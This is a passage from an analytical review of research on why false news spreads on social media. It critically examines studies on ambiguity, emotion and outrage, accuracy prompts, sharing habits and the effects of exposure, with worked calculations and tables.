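Kauk and colleagues repeated the analysis with 123 stories and about 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022. They counted the peaks in each story's daily tweets, ignoring any below a tenth of the story's highest peak and any within a week of a higher one. Nearly half of the stories had a single peak, and one story had 31.

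Their main question was whether stories return because they are false or because their truth is unclear. Fact-checkers' verdicts gave each story a rating x, from −2 for false through 0 for mixed to 2 for true. The researchers then fitted

log μ = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

where μ is the model's underlying rate of peaks. If falsehood makes stories return, β₁ should be negative. If ambiguity does, β₂ should be negative, because x² is smallest for mixed verdicts and largest for clearly true or clearly false ones.

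A model with falsehood alone predicted the number of peaks no better than a model without any ratings. A model with ambiguity alone did better, and the researchers calculate that it was 6.6 times as likely as the falsehood model. The model with both terms fitted best (β₁ = −0.31, β₂ = −0.36), so the curve is highest between "mixed" and "mostly false". The effect of ambiguity held up in most of their further checks, but the effect of falsehood did not, and it disappeared when they controlled for features such as negative wording and the number of followers.

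Even the best model explained less than 7 per cent of the variation between stories. The measure of ambiguity is also indirect, because it is based on fact-checkers' eventual ratings rather than readers' uncertainty at the time. A claim that Snopes rated plainly false may have seemed very uncertain when it first appeared. Only nine stories in the sample were rated "mixed", so the result depends heavily on those rated "mostly false" and "mostly true".

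Kauk and colleagues suggest that uncertainty keeps people looking for more information, which would also explain why retweets fall once someone settles a rumour. This explanation differs from novelty because an unresolved claim can hold people's attention for months after it has stopped being new. The typical story in their data lasted 145 days, while the 2018 test had a 60-day limit, so a returning rumour could easily have been familiar to some users and still have counted as novel.

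### How strong the effect of novelty would have to be

The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly novelty would have to affect reposting to explain the gap between false and true news by itself. Suppose that 73 per cent of false rumours and 27 per cent of true ones are novel, which matches the largest difference in the test, 46 percentage points. In the full data, 38.6 per cent of false cascades and 25.2 per cent of true ones had at least one repost. For novelty to produce that whole gap, a novel rumour would need a 46 per cent chance of a repost and a familiar one a 17 per cent chance, an odds ratio of about 4.

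The calculation assumes that the difference in novelty among retweeted rumours also holds for those that nobody retweeted, which the test did not examine. Still, an odds ratio of 4 is far above anything in the experiments. The confidence intervals of Goebel and colleagues have upper limits of about 1.6 and 1.3, and Vellani and colleagues found that familiar statements did slightly better. Novelty can account for only a small part of the gap unless Twitter users respond much more strongly to a new subject in their feeds than volunteers do to a new piece of evidence about firefighters.

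## Emotion: which feelings false stories evoke and which of them increase sharing

A rumour can score as novel without surprising anyone, so Vosoughi and colleagues checked whether Twitter users had noticed the novelty by looking at the emotions in their replies. They reported that false stories inspired fear, disgust and surprise, while true ones inspired anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. They suggested that these emotions might help explain why people share false news.

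### The 2018 word count

The researchers used a word list from the National Research Council of Canada that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions: anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. A second list covers about 32,000 hashtags. A program removed links, usernames and very common words from each reply, corrected the spelling and counted the matches. Each emotion's score is its share of all matches. If the replies to a tweet contain five surprise words, three fear words and two sadness words, the tweet scores 50 per cent for surprise, 30 for fear and 20 for sadness.

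| Emotion in replies | Higher for | D |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | False rumours | 0.205 |
| Disgust | False rumours | 0.102 |
| Joy | True rumours | 0.061 |
| Trust | True rumours | 0.060 |
| Anticipation | True rumours | 0.038 |
| Sadness | True rumours | 0.037 |

The abstract lists fear among the emotions that false stories inspired, but Vosoughi and colleagues give no D for fear or anger in the text. For the four emotions that true rumours inspired more, the differences are very small. Only the differences for surprise and disgust exceed the significance threshold of about 0.07 for a test that counts each rumour once.

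The small differences may also be a side effect of scoring each emotion as a share of the total, because more surprise in the replies to false rumours would by itself lower the scores for every other emotion. Suppose the replies to a true rumour contain one word each for trust, joy, sadness and anticipation, and the replies to a false rumour contain the same four words and one surprise word. Trust then scores 25 per cent for the true rumour and 20 per cent for the false one, although both sets of replies contain one trust word.

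Only 23 per cent of the false cascades (18,645) and 14 per cent of the true ones (3,499) had any replies, so the results describe the minority of tweets that received replies.

A reply also records the reaction of someone who may not have shared the story. Someone who writes "Wow, you actually believe this?" adds a surprise word to the count while rejecting the claim. Such replies are probably common in these data, because the researchers found many of the rumours through replies that linked to a fact-check. Vosoughi and colleagues also counted words of disagreement and found 13 per cent more of them in replies to false rumours, with no significant difference in words of agreement. They drew no conclusions from this, since the two kinds together made up only a few per cent of all words, but the extra disagreement is consistent with some of the surprise being disbelief.

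### Which emotions went with larger cascades

In 2021, Pröllochs and colleagues used the same cascades and word list to test whether the emotions were associated with wider spread. According to their methods, they scored the replies, as the 2018 team had done. Their abstract refers to the emotions that rumours "convey", which wrongly suggests that they scored the original tweets.

They began with sentiment, the share of positive words minus the share of negative ones. Their model of cascade size was

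log E(size) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂F + β₃s + β₄(F × s) + u

where F is 1 for a false rumour and 0 for a true one, and s is the sentiment score in standard deviations. The x stands for facts about the original poster, such as the number of followers, and u is an adjustment for each rumour that absorbs its topic and other fixed features. The effect of sentiment is β₃ for true rumours and β₃ + β₄ for false ones.

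True rumours spread further when the replies were more negative, and false rumours spread further when the replies were more positive. In the abstract, the researchers report that false rumours spread to 61 per cent more users for each standard deviation increase in positive sentiment. But that figure comes from β₄ alone (e^β₄ = 1.61), which measures the difference between the effects for false and true rumours. The effect for false rumours is β₃ + β₄, and β₃, the effect for true rumours, is negative, so the increase must be less than 61 per cent. It must also be more than 27 per cent, because the researchers report that sentiment had a larger effect for false rumours than for true ones, which is possible only if β₃ is less than half the size of β₄.

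The study grouped the eight emotions into four pairs, following the psychologist Robert Plutchik's theory that basic emotions come in opposites, and subtracted one member of each pair from the other: anticipation minus surprise, anger minus fear, trust minus disgust, and joy minus sadness. False cascades were larger when the replies leaned towards anticipation, anger and trust. The balance of joy and sadness made no significant difference.

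| Emotion in replies | More common for | False cascades with more of it were |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | False rumours | Smaller |
| Disgust | False rumours | Smaller |
| Fear | False rumours | Smaller |
| Anger | True rumours | Larger |
| Anticipation | True rumours | Larger |
| Trust | True rumours | Larger |
| Joy | True rumours | Not clearly different |
| Sadness | True rumours | Not clearly different |

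Three emotions were more common in replies to false rumours than in replies to true ones, and among false rumours all three were associated with smaller cascades. This is a serious problem for the 2018 paper's emotional explanation, because if surprise and disgust had made people share, the false rumours that provoked the most of them should have spread furthest. Taken at face value, these results mean that false rumours spread further than true ones despite provoking more of these emotions.

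The subtraction makes it hard to tell whether anger went with larger cascades or fear went with smaller ones, because either would produce the same result. Pröllochs and colleagues also entered all eight emotions separately and again found larger false cascades with anticipation, trust and anger. They consider that analysis less reliable, because the eight shares must add up to one and so can't vary independently.

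The pattern makes sense if the words in replies reflect whether people believed the rumour. People who believe a false story may reply with words of trust, while those who don't may reply with astonishment or disgust. The pattern would then match experiments showing that people are more willing to share what they believe is accurate.

Popularity could also change the replies. A rumour that stays among the poster's friends will get different answers from one that reaches thousands of strangers. Pröllochs and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, but they mention an argument that estimates like theirs should be close to causal ones because a tweet exists before its cascade. That argument would apply to the tweet's wording but not to the replies, which arrive while the cascade is growing.

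The word list is also crude. It counts "strike" as an anger word even in a report of an air strike, "police" and "official" as words of trust, and "food" as a word of joy. When people rated the sentiment and emotions in a set of rumours, their ratings correlated with the word-list scores at 0.11 for sentiment and 0.13 for emotions. The scores therefore account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, though the researchers took the correlations as support for the method because both were statistically significant.

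### Emotion in the posts themselves

Other researchers have used different tools and found less difference between true and false rumours. In *Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained to recognise emotion to score each tweet in three collections from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Rumours were more negative than other tweets in all three collections, by 0.07 to 0.25 points.

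Within the rumours, falsehood made no consistent difference:

| Average score of the original tweets | True | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME (rumours about nine news events) | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Twitter15 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Twitter16 | 0.11 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

False rumours were less negative than true ones in the first collection, about equally negative in the second and more negative in the third, which had only 63 rumours of each kind. Unverified rumours were the most negative in all three. They also drew the most negative replies in every collection except Twitter16, though by a small margin. Negative feeling may have more to do with uncertainty than with falsehood. Similarly, ambiguity was a better predictor than falsehood of whether old rumours would return.

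Emotional appeals are common in misinformation. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. About 65 per cent of the claims contained an emotional appeal and 30 per cent appealed to fear. Appeals to authority were just as common as emotional ones. These percentages don't show that false claims are more emotional than true ones, since accurate reports about wars and epidemics can be frightening too.

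*Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) found that false rumours spread more than true ones on average, and that the difference depended on two kinds of moral emotion in the wording of the original tweets. False rumours spread more than true ones when the tweets had many words that condemn other people, such as words of anger or contempt. Words for emotions about oneself, such as shame or guilt, were linked to less spread. The emotion scores came from the original tweets, so later readers' reactions could not have influenced them. However, the study covers only one subject during one crisis, and tweets that condemn people may differ from other tweets in many ways besides emotion.

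### Do unreliable sources provoke more outrage?

Condemning others is central to moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. The largest study of outrage and misinformation, *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024), includes eight observational studies and two experiments. Four of the observational studies covered 1,063,298 links on Facebook and four covered 44,529 tweets on Twitter, while the experiments had 1,475 participants.

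The observational studies classified each link by the reliability of its source rather than by its own accuracy, although the researchers confirmed that fact-checkers had rated more of the unreliable sites' content false or misleading than the reliable sites' content. On Facebook, they counted the Anger reactions to each link. On Twitter, they used software trained to recognise outrage in people's responses.

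The researchers also controlled for who posted the links. People who follow unreliable sites may be angrier in general, and their anger could make the sites' articles look more provocative than they are. One pair of studies therefore compared links to unreliable sites with links to trustworthy sites posted by the same users. Another pair used only articles posted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to inflame American politics. The agency presumably chose both its reliable and its unreliable articles to provoke people.

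| Twitter comparison | Tweets | Odds ratio for outrage, unreliable v. trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Articles posted by the Russian agency, 2017 | 3,329 | 2.66 |
| Any links to the sites the agency had used, 2020–2021 | 10,550 | 1.87 |
| Links posted by the same users, 2020–2021 | 16,617 | 1.57 |
| Sites rated on a continuous scale of quality, 2020–2021 | 14,033 | 1.35 |

The average odds ratio is 1.86. At that ratio, if 20 per cent of links to trustworthy sites provoked outrage, about 32 per cent of links to unreliable sites would. The matched comparison gave a lower figure than the two before it, which suggests that differences between audiences might explain some of the gap but not all of it.

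On Facebook, all four studies found that links to unreliable sites were more strongly associated with Anger reactions than with Love, Happy, Sad or Wow, even after the researchers controlled for audience size. Wow is the closest Facebook has to a button for surprise, so on this evidence anger distinguishes unreliable sources better than surprise does. In the 2018 word count, by contrast, surprise showed the largest gap. But the Facebook studies and the word count used different labels and measures, and a Facebook user who clicks Wow may not be expressing disbelief.

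Neither platform's data show what people were outraged about. A user may be furious at the politician in a story or at the website for publishing a lie. McLoughlin and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a ranking algorithm might promote the article either way.

### Does outrage make people share?

Posts that provoked outrage got more shares on both platforms. On Twitter, links to trustworthy sites got between 2.4 and 10 times as many shares when the responses contained outrage, and links to unreliable sites between 3.3 and 9 times as many. The association was stronger for unreliable sites in two of the three Twitter studies and for trustworthy sites in the third.

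Ratios this large probably exaggerate the effect of outrage, because popular posts attract more reactions of every kind. Suppose one reply in ten expresses outrage, regardless of the post. A post with one reply has a 10 per cent chance of receiving an outraged reply, and a post with 20 replies has an 88 per cent chance. Posts with outraged replies would then be more popular even if outrage had no effect on sharing. On Facebook, the association remained after controlling for audience size, which partly addresses this problem, but posts with the same audience size can still differ in how interesting they are.

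The first experiment avoids this problem. McLoughlin and colleagues showed 730 people 20 headlines that Snopes had individually rated as true or false. They had used earlier tests to make sure that half the headlines would provoke a lot of outrage and half only a little. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines (coefficient 0.25, 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40). Whether a headline was false made no detectable difference (−0.08, from −0.24 to 0.07).

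Outrage seemed to increase sharing equally for true and false headlines, but the experiment could not measure this precisely. The estimated difference between the two effects was −0.002, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.31, so a difference as large as the effect of outrage itself remains possible. (The paper prints a P value of 0.09 for this estimate, which can't be right. An estimate so close to the middle of its interval implies a P value of about 0.99.)

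The researchers describe the effect of outrage as causal, which is a little too strong because the outrageous and calm headlines were about different events. If more of the outrageous headlines were about politics, for example, people might have wanted to share them for that reason. A cleaner test would show some readers a calm headline and others an outrageous one about the same event.

Outrage has stronger evidence behind it than surprise or disgust, both that false stories provoke it more often and that it increases sharing. The experiment also suggests that people may be no more drawn to false headlines than to true ones that provoke similar outrage. But it can't show that outrage explains the gap outside the laboratory, because the researchers chose equal numbers of outrageous true and false headlines, which removed any natural difference in how often each provokes outrage.

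As a rough calculation, assume again that 20 per cent of links to trustworthy sites and 32 per cent of links to unreliable ones provoke outrage. If outrage raised sharing by a fifth, unreliable links would get only about 2 per cent more shares on average than trustworthy ones. Outrage would have to raise sharing by about 68 per cent to produce the 7 per cent advantage that Mosleh and colleagues found when they compared links from the same user. Even if it multiplied sharing tenfold, the highest figure from Twitter, unreliable links would get only 38 per cent more shares. Outrage could therefore plausibly explain a modest advantage, but not a fivefold difference like the one between the average cascades of 2018.

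### Sharing without reading

McLoughlin and colleagues also examined whether outrage makes people care less about accuracy. Facebook's data include how often users shared a link without reading it first. Links with more Anger reactions were shared unread more often, and in all three studies this relationship was stronger for unreliable sites than for reliable ones. The difference was clear in the first study (0.63 compared with 0.50) but tiny in the other two (0.33 compared with 0.31, and 0.31 compared with 0.30).

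The researchers conclude that outrage strengthens motives for sharing other than accuracy, but their evidence is weak. They counted how often people shared a link without reading it, and that count will rise if the link gets more shares of every kind. The relevant figure is the proportion of shares that were unread. Other emotional reactions also had similar effects, so the result isn't specific to outrage.

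In the second experiment, 745 people rated headlines for accuracy. They rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and outrage had no significant effect on how well they told the two apart. But the interval was wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction.

### The dispute over moral and emotional words

In an earlier paper, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues analysed about 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional went with about 20 per cent more retweets. They called this effect moral contagion.

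Burton, Cruz and Hahn objected in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021) that such a correlation is easy to find in a huge and noisy set of tweets. To show this, they built a deliberately absurd rival model, "XYZ contagion", based on how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Moral contagion performed no better than XYZ contagion across several sets of tweets.

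Brady and colleagues later published a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis of the available studies. They again found that moral-emotional words went with more sharing, although the average effect was smaller than in 2017. This is good evidence that the original result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about causes, since writers who choose moral language may also choose subjects that people want to discuss. The dispute also concerns tweets in general, and a preference for moral language would favour false news only if false stories used more of it than true ones.

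### Negative headlines and clicks

The website Upworthy used to show different visitors different headlines for the same article and record which got the most clicks, which makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from that of subject. Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, with some 5.7 million clicks, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, from roughly 15.4 clicks per thousand views to 15.8.

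The effect is small, but the evidence that it is causal is strong, because the article stayed the same and visitors did not know they were in a test. The tests measured clicks, not shares, and did not compare true stories with false ones. Robertson said in PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests* that the team was investigating whether people have different motives for reading and sharing. Different motives could explain why negative words raised clicks on Upworthy while positive replies were associated with wider spread of false rumours on Twitter, although the two findings also concern different kinds of text, headlines in one case and readers' replies in the other.

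The Upworthy headlines date from 2012 to 2015 and come from one of the sites that invented clickbait. Negative words increased clicks throughout the period, but people clicked on the stories less over time. Robertson suspects the clickbait style worked best when it was new.

### Why people's stated intentions differ from their behaviour

A recent experiment suggests that people now dislike clickbait, or at least say they do. Vijaykumar (2026), in *The clickbait paradox*, asked 203 adults to rate true and false mock social media posts, with some of each kind written as clickbait and some in a plain style. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely if the post was clickbait. Clickbait reduced reported engagement mainly among people who knew more about how news media work.

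False posts attracted less engagement overall than true ones, but not less sharing. Clickbait style made posts seem less truthful and credible, especially accurate ones. A publisher who gives a true story a sensational headline may therefore lose some of the trust the story would have earned.

In an experiment reported in *Problematic social media use is associated with believing in and engaging with fake news* (2025), people said they were more likely to click on and share fake posts than real ones, although they rated the real ones as more credible. They reported no difference in how likely they were to like or comment on the two kinds. With the Snopes headlines, this makes three experiments in which people were at least as willing to share false posts as true ones, whereas participants in the experiments on interestingness preferred to share true stories. The results may differ because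 the researchers chose different stories.

The preference for plain posts does not directly contradict the Upworthy result. Vijaykumar compared clickbait with a plain style, whereas Robertson and colleagues compared more and less negative headlines on a site where most headlines were already clickbait. People may also misjudge what they would do. Few of us intend to click on a headline we consider manipulative, but on a busy feed we may click before thinking. Vijaykumar's participants also had to judge whether the posts were true, which may have made them more suspicious than usual, and the posts did not come from anyone they knew.

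An average rating also gives every participant equal weight, however much they share on real platforms. If supersharers are as rare as they were among American voters in 2020, a random sample of 203 adults would more likely than not include none. An experiment of that size can show how a typical reader reacts to clickbait or outrage, but the people who account for most of the false news in circulation may react differently.

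## Why people share stories they do not believe

People can share a story without believing it. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues measured how far sharing and belief can diverge in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021). Their first experiment had 1,015 American participants and 36 news items, each with a headline, an opening sentence and a picture. Half of the items were true and half false, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans.

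Dizikes (2021), in *On social media, most people do care about accurate news*, reports that participants would have considered sharing 37.4 per cent of the false items that suited their politics, but rated only 18.2 per cent of such items accurate. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, explain that they randomly assign each participant in these experiments to one question or the other, although Dizikes's article reads as if the same people answered both. The two groups should therefore hold similar beliefs. Even if people would consider sharing every item they believed, that would account for only 18.2 of the 37.4 per cent. Roughly, then, they would consider sharing at least 19.2 per cent of the items without believing them, which is just over half of all the items they would consider sharing.

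The gap between what people believed and what they would share was wider for some headlines. According to a press account quoted on downes.ca, only 16 per cent of conservatives rated as true a false report that more than 500 "migrant caravaners" had been arrested with suicide vests, but over half were willing to share it. Across all the headlines, people were six percentage points more likely to share true headlines than false ones, and 20 points more likely to share headlines that matched their politics than ones that didn't. When they judged accuracy, truth mattered far more than politics.

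Whether people share a non-partisan story can also be unrelated to whether it is true. Shephard, Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday non-partisan fake news*, asked 82 politics students in the UK about 42 plain news items on subjects such as health and crime. The students would have shared 30 per cent of the real items and 32 per cent of the fake ones, not a significant difference. But the researchers made many of the fake items by exaggerating a figure in a real story, so the students may have believed them.

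### Inattention to accuracy

Pennycook and Rand argue that many people who share false stories would recognise them as false if they stopped to think. In their model, the utility a person expects from sharing story x is

U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) is how false the story is, and the C terms are its other qualities, such as humour or agreement with the person's politics. Each β is how much the person cares about one of these qualities. Each a is 1 if they are thinking about that quality at that moment and 0 if not, and they can think about only some of the qualities at once. The higher U is, the more likely they are to share the story.

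For example, Ana sees a funny false story that flatters her party. She gives accuracy a weight of 3, support for her party 2 and humour 1, but she can attend to only two of the three.

| What Ana thinks about | Utility of sharing |
|---|---|
| Party and humour | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Accuracy and party | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Accuracy and humour | −3 + 1 = −2 |

Ana cares about accuracy more than anything else, but she will still be inclined to share the story when she isn't thinking about accuracy. Reminding her about it could stop her without changing what she values. The same reminder should have no effect on someone who knows the story is false and doesn't care.

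The 2021 team tested this with 1,507 people. To remind half of them about accuracy, the team first had them rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline. Everyone then decided which political headlines to share. People who got no reminder would have shared 33 per cent of the true headlines and 28 per cent of the false ones. With the reminder, the figures were 34 and 22 per cent.

In a later experiment with 710 people, some had to judge the accuracy of every headline before deciding whether to share it. This cut the proportion of false headlines they would share from about 30 per cent to 15. The researchers concluded that inattention explained about 50 per cent of the sharing of false headlines, mistaken belief about 33 per cent and knowing dishonesty or indifference about 16 per cent. The figure for inattention is probably too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that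 a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they would knowingly do so on Facebook.

The field test on Twitter avoided this problem because the users did not know they were in a study. The team set up harmless-looking bot accounts, such as one about cooking, which followed people who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars. The bots then sent a private message to 5,379 users who followed them back, asking whether a non-political headline was accurate. Each user got the message on a randomly chosen date, so the researchers could compare users who had just received it with those still waiting. In the 24 hours after the message, users shared links to more trustworthy news sites. Because the trust ratings applied to whole sites, the result does not show whether the individual stories were more accurate.

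### How large and lasting the effect of a prompt is

The same two psychologists later combined all 20 of the American experiments on accuracy prompts that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, included their unpublished experiments, so the average does not depend on which results reached a journal. They put willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1:

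| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent and had no significant effect on true ones. Pennycook and Rand also report that "sharing discernment", the difference between willingness to share true and false headlines, rose by 72 per cent, a large figure only because the difference was so small to begin with. A single question about one headline reduced the sharing of false news by 8 per cent, and combinations of prompts reduced it by 16.5 per cent.

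Even a reduction of a tenth could make cascades much smaller, as in the branching process described earlier. This assumes that people on a real platform respond as they do in a survey, and that the people who do most of the sharing respond too. Pennycook and Rand don't know whether their samples included any of the heaviest sharers of misinformation. Across eight of the experiments, they also found no detectable effect among the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. The prompt may therefore not work on the least attentive people, perhaps because they ignore it.

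Nobody has shown that the effect of the prompts lasts longer than a day. Within a survey of 20 to 30 headlines it did not fade significantly, although it was somewhat stronger for the first four headlines (0.065) than for the rest (0.045). The Twitter test was too small to detect any effect beyond 24 hours. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect a lasting effect from a brief shift of attention. A platform would therefore have to repeat the prompts, and users might learn to ignore them.

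The best evidence that prompts work by drawing attention to accuracy is that they reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt was 0.77. However, participants who guessed what the researchers wanted would also have held back the least plausible headlines. Simply telling people that others valued accuracy had little effect, which counts against this explanation, because it should have made them at least as eager to look responsible.

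### Habit and rewards

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, place more of the blame on platforms. They argue that likes and comments reward people for posting whatever attracts attention, and that after enough repetition, people share when they see a share button, without thinking about the consequences. In their research with 2,476 people, the 15 per cent with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the false news shared, as Madrid (2023) reports.

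Habitual sharers therefore passed on between 2.4 and 3.8 times as many false stories per person as the other participants. People who share automatically will also pass on more true stories, so this alone does not show that habit makes people favour false ones. It does suggest that share counts can reflect the habits of a minority.

Unlike the inattention account, the habit account also predicts that a reminder about accuracy should have less effect on people who share automatically. The paper's second study tested whether rating headlines for accuracy changed what people, especially habitual sharers, chose to share. But Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, by a group that checks psychology papers, describes many problems with reproducing the study's results from the original data and code. The study is therefore weak evidence for either account.

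Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested rewards more directly in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*. They showed 288 people 100 posts taken from PolitiFact, half of them true, on a simulated social network. Participants chose which posts to share. One group got no feedback, while the others saw how many people had liked, disliked, trusted or distrusted each post they shared, depending on their group.

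| Feedback | True posts shared minus false posts shared (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Likes | 8.1 |
| Dislikes | 9.2 |
| Trusts | 17.6 |
| Distrusts | 17.5 |

Feedback about trust roughly doubled the difference, so rewards can change what people share. With likes, the difference was the same as with no feedback. This counts against the idea that likes quickly make people careless about truth, but a habit built over years of scrolling would not form in a single session, and participants may already have had such habits. The trust buttons may also have worked partly by repeatedly reminding people to consider accuracy, rather than by rewarding them.

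### Group loyalty and second opinions

People may also share a false story to show which side they are on. The 20-point effect of politics on sharing fits this explanation, though people could favour stories that suit their politics for other reasons, such as finding them more interesting. But Pennycook and Rand found that accuracy prompts improved sharing more for headlines that matched a participant's politics than for those that didn't. If loyalty led people to share stories they knew to be false, the prompts should have done least for the headlines that matched.

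That result makes it unlikely that most partisan sharing of falsehoods is deliberate. Loyalty could still be a motive, because people may be thinking about it when they forget about accuracy. Some people also share false stories knowingly. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, lists expected social rewards, interest and entertainment among their reasons. Comparing whether people share the same story in private and in front of their political allies would test signalling more clearly, but none of these experiments did this.

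Other people share a story because they want to know whether it is true. Saling, Mallal and colleagues (2021), in *No one is immune to misinformation*, surveyed 1,397 subscribers to CoronaCheck, an Australian fact-checking newsletter about COVID-19. Of these, 339 (24 per cent) admitted that they had shared a claim without knowing whether it was true, and gave a reason:

| Reason | Share of the 339 |
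|---|---|
| To get a second opinion on its accuracy | 38.3% |
| It seemed interesting | 35.7% |
| For entertainment | 12.4% |
| To support a cause | 7.1% |
| To warn others | 2.4% |
| No answer | 4.1% |

(The paper's text gives "approximately 37%" for interest, which excludes people who gave no answer.) Only about 9 per cent of the subscribers surveyed had shared an uncertain claim mainly to get a second opinion. Seventy per cent of the sample were 60 or older, and readers of a fact-checking newsletter may be unusually keen to check things, or to say that they were checking. Being unsure about a claim is also different from disbelieving it. Still, sharing a claim to get a second opinion on it is nearly the opposite of endorsing it, and a platform's count of shares doesn't distinguish the two. The second most common reason fits the evidence that people share stories that would be interesting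 if true.

### Whether seeing false stories changes beliefs

If people share stories they do not believe, their followers may not believe them either. The largest direct test of this is *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, which Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues published in Science Advances in 2026. The team included researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms. The study combined an analysis of what American users saw with a field experiment, according to the University of Warsaw, where one of the researchers works.

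The team called a source untrustworthy if Meta had penalised it at least twice after fact-checkers found misinformation in its posts. Such sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1 per cent on Instagram. On Facebook, 23 per cent of users accounted for about 80 per cent of the exposure to these sources.

For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70 per cent. Total exposure fell by less, about 54 per cent on each platform, as AdNews reported in *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026). Facebook users went from an average of 5.6 views of untrustworthy content a day to 2.6, and Instagram users from 22.9 to 10.6. The researchers found no significant effect on any of ten outcomes, including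 belief in false claims, trust in the media and political polarisation. They also found none among the heaviest consumers of such content, although those estimates were less precise.

In a companion experiment during the same election, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. This also had no measurable effect on belief in false claims.

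These experiments are good evidence that removing some misinformation from a person's feed for a few months does not greatly change their beliefs, but they can't rule out small changes. With about 8,000 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss a fall of one percentage point in the share who believed a claim. Across the 231 million American Facebook accounts in the study, one point is 2.3 million people.

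The experiment also removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out other limits of the experiment in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). It counted anything the fact-checkers had not caught as trustworthy. From early November 2020, Meta was also using 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods for everyone, so the comparison group did not have ordinary feeds. One reanalysis of a companion study estimated that these measures had cut the proportion of untrustworthy content by about 24 per cent.

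The experiment also does not show what would have happened if the participants had never seen the false stories. Some had used Facebook for years, and removing new posts would not erase beliefs they already held. This may be why the result differs from that of Vellani and colleagues, who found that seeing a statement even once made it seem slightly more accurate. They measured belief in statements people had just seen, whereas an election survey may cover claims that were not in the removed posts.

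In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) observed people's ordinary social media use without changing it. He used data from two large panels of Americans, one on the 2020 election and one on COVID-19, including records of what people did online. He separated differences between people from changes within the same person to test whether someone gets worse at telling true claims from false ones when they use a platform more than usual. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in this ability.

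This is reassuring about social media use as a whole, but a weak test of the effects of false news. If about 1 per cent of a typical feed comes from untrustworthy sources, an extra hour online brings mostly other material, including accurate news that might offset the harm. People may also use social media more when they are following the news closely elsewhere.

Neither approach can measure how popular falsehoods change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when feeds rank posts by engagement, people learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that alters some users' feeds would miss this effect because both groups see posts from the same supply.

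### What each signal records

Globig and colleagues also compared several signals on the same posts, which is rare. In an earlier experiment, 106 people could react to each of the 100 posts with any of four buttons. The percentages below are calculated from two figures in the paper: how often people used each button, and the gap between true and false posts. The sharing row comes from the separate group that received no feedback.

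| Response | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 22% | 16% |
| Dislike | 22% | 25% |
| Share | 32% | 24% |
| Trust | 33% | 23% |
| Distrust | 26% | 42% |

Likes and shares both favoured true posts over false ones by about 1.4 to 1. The distrust button separated true posts from false ones best, but it still measured what people thought was true, and they were often wrong.

Likes and comments may reflect accuracy a little better than shares do. In both Vijaykumar's experiment and the 2025 experiment on problematic social media use, false posts did worse relative to true ones on likes and comments than on shares.

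| Signal | What it records | How closely it follows judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Curiosity about a headline or picture, usually before reading the story | Poorly. People said they would click more on fake posts that they rated less credible |
| Share | A decision to show the story to others, whether to endorse it, entertain them or ask about it | Loosely. People would share about twice as many politically congenial false stories as they would call accurate |
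| Comment | A reaction that someone took the trouble to write, including disbelief | Unclear from a count, because a correction adds as much as praise. The wording is more useful |
| Like | Approval of the story, its message or the person who posted it | Loosely, perhaps slightly better than a share |
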